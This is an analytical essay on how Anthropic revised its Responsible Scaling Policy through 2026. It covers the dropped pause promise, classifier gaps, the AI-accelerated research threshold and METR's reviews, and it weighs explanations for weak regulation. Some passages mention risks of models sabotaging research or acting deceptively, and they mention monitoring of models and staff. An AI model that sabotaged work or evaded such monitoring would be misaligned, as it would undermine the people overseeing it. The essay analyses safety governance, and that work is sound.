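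The classifiers' coverage had gaps. Anthropic exempts some customers with legitimate needs, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. A more serious gap was accidental, or at least long undisclosed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers were not running until April 2026, eleven months after Opus 4's release, on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. This was a failure of the commitment even if none of them sought a weapon, because the commitment was supposed to make dangerous help reliably hard to get.

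### Why the same evidence did not move legislators

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it acknowledged that this had mostly not happened. It had treated its uncertainty as a reason for safeguards, but that uncertainty made "a weak external case" for imposing them on the whole industry.

The earlier example of the two legislators shows why. Before any test, the sceptic thinks a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and the worried legislator thinks 50 percent. Suppose every dangerous model would pass a set of quick biology tests, and so would 80 percent of harmless ones. When the model passes, the sceptic's estimate rises only to about 2.5 percent, and the worried legislator's to about 56 percent. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but they disagree as much as before. A precautionary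 trigger also goes off for many harmless models, and the sceptic objects most to such false alarms.

Anthropic could add safeguards without persuading a sceptic that they were needed. It had already agreed that failing to show the model was safe would be reason enough, it was deciding only about its own product, and it could remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary. A legislature that required the same of every developer would impose costs on companies that had never accepted that burden of proof. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without the filters around it, so the same rule might amount to a ban on publishing weights.

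Legislators also could not check most of the evidence. Anthropic withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about, to avoid helping anyone attempt them. This was sensible, but it meant asking officials to trust the company's judgement about a danger it had not confirmed.

Evidence from real users may eventually be more persuasive than tests. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the company's report before publication and called its findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. Such cases show that the threat exists outside the laboratory, but not how much the models would have helped. State programmes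 also have expertise that the novice in the standard example lacks.

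## How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and what followed in 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards, it would stop training or delay release until the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise.

Anthropic had already loosened smaller commitments. In 2023, it promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, before training an ASL-3 model. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept that promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that it had defined capability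 thresholds for ASL-4, but it had not published the warning tests.

Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before that release. According to Anthropic's version history, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work mainly on the policy, later wrote that some people had believed the company was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. He thought that goal was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready on time, under the new, easier standard.

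### What replaced the promise

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Policy before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Delay training or release | No general duty to delay |
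| Help for novices with known weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Theft of weights by a hostile state | Anthropic must protect against it at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | One threshold, close to the old higher one; a plan for research, monitoring and reporting |
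| Public account of risk | Mainly reports on individual models | A report every three to six months on all released models and some internal ones |

GovAI describes the change as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

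Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Another is to find jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic grades its own progress towards these goals and may change them, though it says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

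In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain how dangerous its models are with their safeguards in place and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports must cover any model the company uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if it never releases the model. Companies usually test models shortly before release, but a model can be stolen or can sabotage research earlier, while only employees are using it.

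The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the added risk small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the company's conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive an almost complete version of the report. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

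Anthropic still makes two narrow promises to delay, both in its appendix on competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when the race is close and some developers are careless, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

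Anthropic still has legal duties. As a signatory to the EU Code of Practice, it may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, though it sets the criteria itself. A commenter pointed this out to Karnofsky after he wrote that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause under certain circumstances.

### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting the policy. It said its test results were too ambiguous to convince others that the danger was real. It also said governments had moved slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic had expected that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the danger and governments would help impose safeguards.

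Anthropic's third reason was that no single company could provide the safeguards for the higher levels. RAND, the research institute that worked with METR on the Canary project, defines five security levels for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Anthropic quotes RAND's finding that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

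RAND's finding supports only part of this argument, because Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, one level lower, for the most dangerous models. GovAI equates SL4 with the old ASL-4 standard. The rest of the argument relies on Anthropic's own judgement of what is practical. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers that soon, except by pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

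Anthropic had known in 2023 that this security would take years, and had intended the promise to pause to cover those years. By 2026, the company thought that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

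The old policy had an escape clause covering such competitors, so Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the clause when it needed to. Karnofsky thought this would have been defensible but preferred to change the policy early. Otherwise, he thought, staff would have had two incompatible plans, the official safeguards and the more achievable ones they were working on. He also doubted that using the clause would usefully alarm the public while the evidence of danger remained unclear, and he thought a last-minute change would encourage rivals to drop their own promises.

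### The pressure not to declare a threshold crossed

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year, gave another reason, which he considered more important than the political climate. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid certain conclusions about its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, for weapons or for automated research, it would have to pause or slow down. That could do the company extreme damage, and he expected little public benefit, because competitors would carry on and sceptics would see a false alarm.

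He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards would be strong enough. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But as models improved, it would have had to make these decisions more often and with more at stake.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that its precautions would not depend on that judgement alone. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower threshold.

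Karnofsky also thought that the old policy misdirected effort. The ASL-3 target for resisting jailbreaks had been ambitious but achievable, and it got many departments to cooperate on work that some would otherwise have neglected. The security target had more mixed results. He worried that the company had concentrated on protecting model weights at the expense of many small, dull improvements in general security. For ASL-4, he said, staff could either try long shots that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement did not apply soon. He compared the old targets to aiming for a world record in a five-kilometre race, and said that runners usually go faster when they aim for a personal best.

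Anthropic had hoped the old policy would act as a "forcing function" that made safety work urgent. Karnofsky thought most of the pressure had come from staff knowing that leaders supported a public goal. He also thought embarrassment and performance reviews would still motivate people without the threat of a halt, though he called all this an open question. A manager whose project is late can explain away an embarrassing report much more easily than a halt in training.

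The incentive problem was real, but it affects any rule under which a company must judge evidence that could cost it money. Anthropic removed most of the consequences of finding a model dangerous, which reduced its incentive to avoid that finding. It could instead have kept the consequences and let someone outside the company judge the evidence, though Anthropic says no well-established organisations yet exist for this kind of review.

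### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky wrote that these policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that could become law, and to build agreement about the risks. A substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal, he wrote, and he had never wanted careful companies to slow down while others did not. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and wished the original policy had not given that impression so strongly.

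Karnofsky's earlier writing is consistent with this account, although his 2024 definition of an if-then commitment included delaying development if necessary. In the same paper, he included the escape clause and treated voluntary promises as a step towards regulation. Oliver Habryka, one of the strongest critics of the rewrite, agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent in their conversations.

Habryka's complaint was about other Anthropic employees, who he said had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The phrase alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka said some employees had also told him that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not achieve it. The conversations were private, so outsiders cannot check his account.

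Mowshowitz reproduces a public example from 2023, in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the company's written commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. He said the critic could not have read the policy.

In 2026, Hubinger answered that he had been defending the clarity of the conditions and had never claimed Anthropic would not change them. He also said his case for the policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation. He now considered this extremely unlikely, so he agreed that people should have less confidence in that plan, and he described version 3.0 as a move to a strategy based on transparency.

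His 2023 essay supports the second point, because it treated regulation as essential. The first is weaker, because a company that can remove a condition when it becomes burdensome has not bound itself by stating the condition clearly. People who asked when Anthropic would pause presumably wanted to know what it would do. One commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what to whom.

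Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had broken important promises and should lose some trust for it, but that it was right to admit this before it would have had to pause. He also pointed out that the 2024 escape clause applied only if a careless rival had reached a threshold or was about to, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross first, a change that the argument about competitors does not fully explain. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever accepts a long and costly pause.

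GovAI's researchers were negative at first about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive as they studied the details. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer other measures. They considered the third the best, and had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. But they saw a real loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted governments to act. A report in which the company admits unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead would not, they thought, have the same effect.

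They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without anyone else's cooperation, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They argued that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

### Rivals' clauses and alleged breaches

GovAI feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Some companies had already made their commitments depend on what rivals did. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe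 harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. As written, these conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which could apply before a rival had released anything, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

Google DeepMind had made its security standard depend partly on what other developers did, but later changes to its framework were mostly additions. In September 2025, it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In April 2026, it revised the framework to make security stricter.

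Other disputes were about whether companies had followed their own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were required only if the model could also operate autonomously for long periods, and it did not think anyone had shown that the model could. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

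xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months, but did not do so until August. In July it released Grok 4, then its strongest model, without the customary safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for this. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a report on the model in August, more than a month after its release.

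Both disputes concern duties much milder than a pause. xAI had set a date, so outsiders could see that it was late, whereas OpenAI's critics had to argue about what a sentence meant.

### The first large test of the new policy

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the policy then in force allowed two ways of reaching it. One was a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other was an observed or expected doubling in the pace of progress, so that models improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate. The doubling counted only if it was plausible that automation caused a substantial part of it, and likely that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

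Anthropic had clarified in April that the threshold referred to doubling the pace of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity may not achieve that, because they may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for more computing power. Anthropic employees using its strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

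Anthropic had been close to the threshold since at least the summer. In its August Risk Report, which covered its models as of 15 July, it told the public that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite unpublished version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.

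METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of the report, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

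In May, METR had warned Anthropic that its argument about automated research overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all the work. METR had also objected to the company's use of a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Six months later, Anthropic met the threshold as METR had described, through acceleration and without a model that could replace its researchers.

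### METR's own measurement

On 5 November, METR also published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed around 15 key staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

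The most precise public evidence came from benchmarks, where Anthropic's scores on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this. It saw no evidence of a serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as it learned more.

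In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

METR had far better access than outsiders had to earlier threshold decisions, but its confidence interval included values above and below two, so the benchmarks alone could not show whether the pace had doubled. Readers could not check the rest of the case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, from the report of about 100 pages that METR gave it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that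 this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what caused the acceleration would help competitors speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### What Anthropic had to do, and what it did

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it disclosed its change of position in successive drafts of its prospectus. Zinner traces the changes:

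- On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

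A day before the last of these, Anthropic had published its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A finding based on expectations also gives earlier warning, since benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic did not publish its forecast, or say which models it had in mind or when it expected them, so outsiders could not assess it.

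The finding did not require a pause. In the February text, Anthropic planned five measures for this threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- comprehensive records of AI development, with AI searching them for problems
- systematic assessments of its models' alignment
- better internal testing for jailbreaks
- Risk Reports on all of this work, with at least one outside review

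Anthropic had started the security projects by April and had planned the other measures before it met the threshold. The main new duty was outside review, because the threshold also defined a "highly capable" model in the February text, and a heavily redacted Risk Report on such a model would need a full review. METR's reviews gave the company practice, but METR's assessment of the July models appeared in November, after Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

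The finding could also make Anthropic's promises to delay relevant. These are in the policy's appendix on competitors, which Anthropic kept in the July version. One applies if Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Such evidence would be hard to find with OpenAI so close behind.

The old policy would have required much more. GovAI notes that the new threshold uses the same measure Anthropic had used to define its highest level of automated research. According to Karnofsky, if Anthropic had declared that it had reached that level, it would have had to pause or slow down until it could protect its weights against state-backed attackers, unless it used the escape clause. The old threshold applied to what a model could do, so Anthropic might have argued that a forecast did not trigger it. Even so, this was very close to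 the situation in which Anthropic had promised to stop, and it arose less than nine months after the company dropped that promise.

By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. McCandlish had said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the acceleration within weeks, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security.

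On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company would host outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

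The finding offers some support for Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Once a pause no longer followed automatically, Anthropic declared a major threshold met while the evidence was still uncertain. But it had other reasons to do so. Companies that mislead investors in a prospectus face legal liability, and METR had just published its own estimate. Anthropic may even have had an incentive to declare the threshold met. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting AI that improves itself as the core of the business plan, so investors might take the finding as good news. The August report also shows that the public account was still less candid than the private one after the pause was removed.

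Under the February schedule, Anthropic must publish its next Risk Report by February 2027. For each threshold it has crossed, the company must discuss whether it meets the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. At this threshold, those include a strong argument that neither attackers backed by the most capable states nor its own senior staff could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

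## Competing explanations of the weak adoption

By early 2026, several people who had argued for or against if-then commitments in 2023 agreed that companies and governments had adopted much less than advocates had hoped. They disagreed about why and whether another strategy would have done better. The main exchange took place that February in the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka wrote that if-then commitments were dead and that people should now campaign for rules that take effect at once. Karnofsky replied that the same events were even worse news for campaigns for an immediate pause. Another commenter, who had earlier argued against Habryka, wrote that Habryka's view of company policies had held up better than their own, but disagreed with significant parts of his new comment.

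The participants offered five main explanations, often in combination. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, gave three in one answer that Mowshowitz quotes: political will had changed, other companies had adopted little of substance, and setting sensible thresholds years in advance was extremely hard. Each explanation predicts something different about which rules would succeed and where, so the record can provide evidence for or against it, but there are too few laws and companies to settle the matter.

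### Unclear tests

Perhaps companies and legislators would have acted on a clear test result but never got one. Karnofsky thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough for campaigners to have a realistic chance of winning action worldwide. For example, nine months after adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Thomas considered it partly a success that companies had learned from a voluntary trial how hard it is to set thresholds, before anyone wrote bad ones into law.

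If unclear tests were the main obstacle, governments should have gone further where tests are clearer. Cyber abilities offer a rough comparison, because a tester can check whether a model broke into a computer, while nobody can run a full experiment on whether a model helps people build weapons. The US government set a capability threshold for cyber abilities in June 2026, which fits this explanation. But companies were free to ignore it, so clearer tests did not lead to a binding requirement.

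The timing also suggests that unclear tests don't explain the weak laws. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, eight months before Anthropic released Opus 4. The easy tests were still informative then, because models did badly on them. Newsom did ask for more evidence about AI's capabilities, but the ambiguous results of 2025 cannot explain his veto.

Unclear tests help to explain what companies did later. Chris Painter of METR said that Anthropic had moved to triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. Part 2 of Chan's *Have we already lost* adds that AI was progressing faster than many people had assumed in 2024, and that coding could now be almost completely automated by 2028. If-then commitments relied on researchers improving the tests, and faster progress left them less time than expected to do so.

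### Too little political will

Karnofsky put more weight on politics. He wrote that political will to slow AI as much as safety required had fallen well short of what he and many others had hoped. If so, any rule that might seriously delay the industry would have been hard to get adopted, whatever triggered it.

In a note to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled that the first company policies appeared when the prospects for strong regulation seemed close to their peak. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had recently warned the public about catastrophic risks, and Biden's executive order was about to come out. At the British summit that November, King Charles compared AI to the invention of fire. Anyone extrapolating from those months would have expected a very different 2026. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said the company had misjudged the future political environment. Evan Hubinger,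 whose case for the policies depended on governments making them law, now thought this extremely unlikely.

This explanation predicts that conditional and immediate restrictions would both fail, and that the rules that passed would place little burden on the industry. American law mostly fits this prediction. Karnofsky had noticed that policymakers cared a great deal about whether a safety practice was feasible without unduly slowing the industry, which made it much easier to require what companies already did. Hubinger had counted on the same tendency in 2023. Legislators required companies to publish safety policies, a practice companies had already converged on, but let each company decide when to stop development, on which there was less agreement.

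Chan dated the change to 5 November 2024, when he saw the early US election results and concluded that AI governance would be in "hard mode". He wrote that the new administration had revoked or opposed many developments he considered progress, and had made international cooperation harder by antagonising American allies. But a Democratic governor had vetoed SB 1047 before the election, so the change of administration cannot fully explain the weak adoption.

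Explaining the weak adoption by a lack of political will is circular if the only evidence for it is that strong bills failed. Votes provide some independent evidence, and they suggest that state legislators had more will than governors or the White House. Legislators in California and New York passed stronger bills than their governors would accept, and a Utah House committee backed a bill that the White House opposed. Some of this support may have been shallow, since a legislator can safely vote for a popular bill if the governor is likely to block it.

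In Part 3 of *Have we already lost*, Chan argued that Europe, after its disputes with Washington, had become more likely to take drastic steps against American AI development if its leaders became convinced of the danger. A commenter asked what those steps could be, and suggested that the Netherlands could stop supplying the equipment Taiwan uses to make AI chips. This would slow the growth of computing power without requiring any model tests, but it would take much more political will than the rules Europe has adopted.

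### Competition

A company that keeps a burdensome promise may lose ground to rivals that never made one. If this was the main obstacle, we would expect companies to have kept the easy parts of their commitments and dropped the burdensome parts as the time to act on them approached. Anthropic did roughly that when it kept the safeguards it had already built and gave up the promise that might have stopped its work for years. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said Anthropic would probably lose its relevance as an innovator at the frontier if it stopped while others went ahead. Chan noted that many companies' policies never mentioned withdrawing a model from use, and he thought xAI had plausibly already violated its own policy.

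Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, generalized from such cases. As far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to do something expensive for safety in the future had broken its promise when the time came to act. His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. Anthropic is at least a partial second exception, because it promised its ASL-3 safeguards in 2023 and had them ready in 2025, although it had narrowed the security standard shortly before.

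Competition explains weak laws less well. A national law binds every domestic rival, so companies that held back only for fear of competitors should have welcomed one. Anthropic asked California to make SB 1047 rely less on pre-harm enforcement. It may have had good objections to the bill, and no state or national law would have bound Chinese developers. But its position suggests that companies also had reasons largely unrelated to competition for avoiding binding rules.

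Karnofsky also questioned whether the companies faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would most like to race while the others pause, but all prefer a joint pause to a joint race. An enforceable agreement would then benefit them all. Karnofsky thought that some companies just behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If such a company prefers a joint race to a joint pause, it has no reason to sign an agreement, and only a government can make it stop. He also argued that the leading company can most credibly propose a joint pause, so a careful company that falls behind may lose influence over whether the others slow down.

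He acknowledged that companies' attitudes could change. There was some sign of this in September 2026, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down. They may have preferred a joint slowdown, or they may have supported the call because it required nothing of them until some company had to slow down first.

### No public body to act on a result

Even a clear test result needs someone who can understand it and has the power to respond. Habryka thought nobody in policy had worked out how to arrange this. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, its policy required it to tell the US government that a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, but no US law specified what officials should do with that information.

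If the lack of such a body was the main problem, a jurisdiction that created one should have acted more strongly on test results. The European Commission can now evaluate a model and restrict it, but its enforcement powers began only in August 2026, which is too recent for a fair test. Europe's experience so far suggests that having such a body is not enough, because the EU had one that could have set common thresholds and still let each company choose its own.

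Governments seem to have found it easier to build expertise than to grant authority. Chan observed in Part 3 that most of the government institutes and company safety teams of 2024 still existed, and that many had grown. Governments can also move quickly when they want to, as when the June 2026 order gave US agencies 60 days to produce classified cyber tests. Weak political will may therefore largely explain the lack of a body with power over companies.

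Expertise in evaluations could still matter a great deal in a crisis. If an accident suddenly made legislators willing to act, they would need people who already knew how to test models and interpret the results. Beth Barnes gave this as one reason for METR's work, saying that political will might be much higher at some point and that METR could then help make the response better informed.

### Persuasion put off

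Habryka blamed the strategy itself. He argued that people working on AI policy in 2024 and 2025 concentrated on evaluations and company policies when they should have been telling policymakers directly that AI could cause human extinction. He said that almost every policymaker he had seen seriously consider the subject concluded that preventing artificial superintelligence was paramount. This suggests that direct persuasion can work, though policymakers who seriously considered the subject may have been more open to the argument from the start.

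A conditional promise appealed to sceptics in 2023 because they could accept one without changing their minds about the danger. That also gave them little reason to study the danger or decide how much delay they would accept. If Habryka is right, we would expect legislators who had heard only conditional proposals from advocates to have been unprepared when models neared the thresholds, and those who had heard the full argument to have proposed something stronger.

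Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, complained more sharply that Anthropic and its staff had used the company's commitments to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to harder regulation. Thomas replied that the intention had been to make such regulation more likely, by showing that the commitments worked and bringing them closer to an industry standard. He asked how Anthropic's descriptions of its commitments had hurt the prospects for regulation. Both could be right, since a company may intend its example to lead to a law while officials treat it as a reason to wait.

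Other critics objected that Anthropic treated political will as something outside its influence. One commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, argued that the company's leaders could have helped create that will by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic's leaders had rarely described the situation with enough urgency. One commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that Karnofsky had written "We can't leave this up to the companies" only once, about two-thirds of the way through. Another replied that Anthropic's new risk reports and outside reviews were a way of building outside checks. Karnofsky hoped that regulators would read the new policy as an admission that Anthropic could not keep risks low without their help, but acknowledged that they might dismiss the industry's recommendations as empty talk.

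Chan estimated that most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, now worked at Anthropic, so the field hardly existed independently of the company. Its employees cannot easily campaign for restrictions on their employer. Commenters called his estimate an exaggeration, and one said it was plausible for technical research but false for governance and work on public opinion.

The main evidence against Habryka's explanation is that some people did make the direct case. The Future of Life Institute called for a moratorium in 2023, and supporters of SB 1047 persuaded a large majority of California's legislators, though not the governor. The test results of 2025 were also weak enough that even a well-prepared legislator might not have acted on them. Another campaigner told Habryka that their group had promoted a conditional treaty and would have accepted an unconditional pause, but had found no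 interest in either. The campaigner agreed that money for evaluations should have gone to lobbying and raising awareness, and suggested a fund that would measure how many people each awareness project reached and persuaded, then pay for the most effective ones.

### Where the explanations conflict

Several of these explanations can be true at once, even though they imply different remedies. For example, weak political will can leave a government without a capable regulator, and an unclear test result makes it harder for a company to justify falling behind its rivals.

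| If the main obstacle was | This should have helped | This should have made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear tests | Earlier and larger trials of what people can do with AI | More lobbying with the same evidence |
| Too little political will | A change of government, or an event that alarmed voters | Better tests |
| Competition | A law or agreement that bound all leading developers | A stricter promise by one company |
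| No public body | An agency that could test models and restrict them | A clear result sent to officials without that power |
| Persuasion put off | Direct talks with legislators from 2023 | A better-written company policy |

The explanations that conflict most sharply are unclear tests and weak will. In the earlier example, the sceptical legislator thinks a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do harm of 100. If the burden of safeguards is 10 on the same scale, the sceptic will require them once their estimate exceeds 10 percent. A test result could raise the estimate that far if dangerous models were about 5.4 times as likely as harmless ones to pass the test. For the quick tests in the earlier example, the ratio was only 1.25, but researchers could plausibly build something better.

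Now suppose the legislator also fears that safeguards will give China the lead or anger a powerful industry, and so puts their cost at 90. The legislator will require them only if the chance of danger exceeds 90 percent. Dangerous models would then have to be about 440 times as likely to pass the test as harmless ones. If the legislator puts the cost above 100, even proof that the model is dangerous will not be enough. If legislators lacked political will in this sense throughout, spending on better tests could not have changed the law, although it may have improved companies' safeguards.

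The two main participants also treated political will differently. Karnofsky saw it mostly as a condition that a strategy had to suit, while Habryka saw it as something a strategy should produce. Deciding between them would require comparing how legislators' views changed after direct briefings with how views changed among similar legislators who received none. Habryka's impressions of the policymakers he met are a start, but there was no comparison group.

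### Would direct regulation have done better?

Habryka claimed that there had been much less appetite for conditional rules than for direct regulation. Because so little legislation had passed, he took the proposals of concerned members of Congress as the best evidence, and he had seen many more for direct regulation. He considered the liability provisions of SB 1047 the closest anyone had come to success, and said they did not depend on evaluations.

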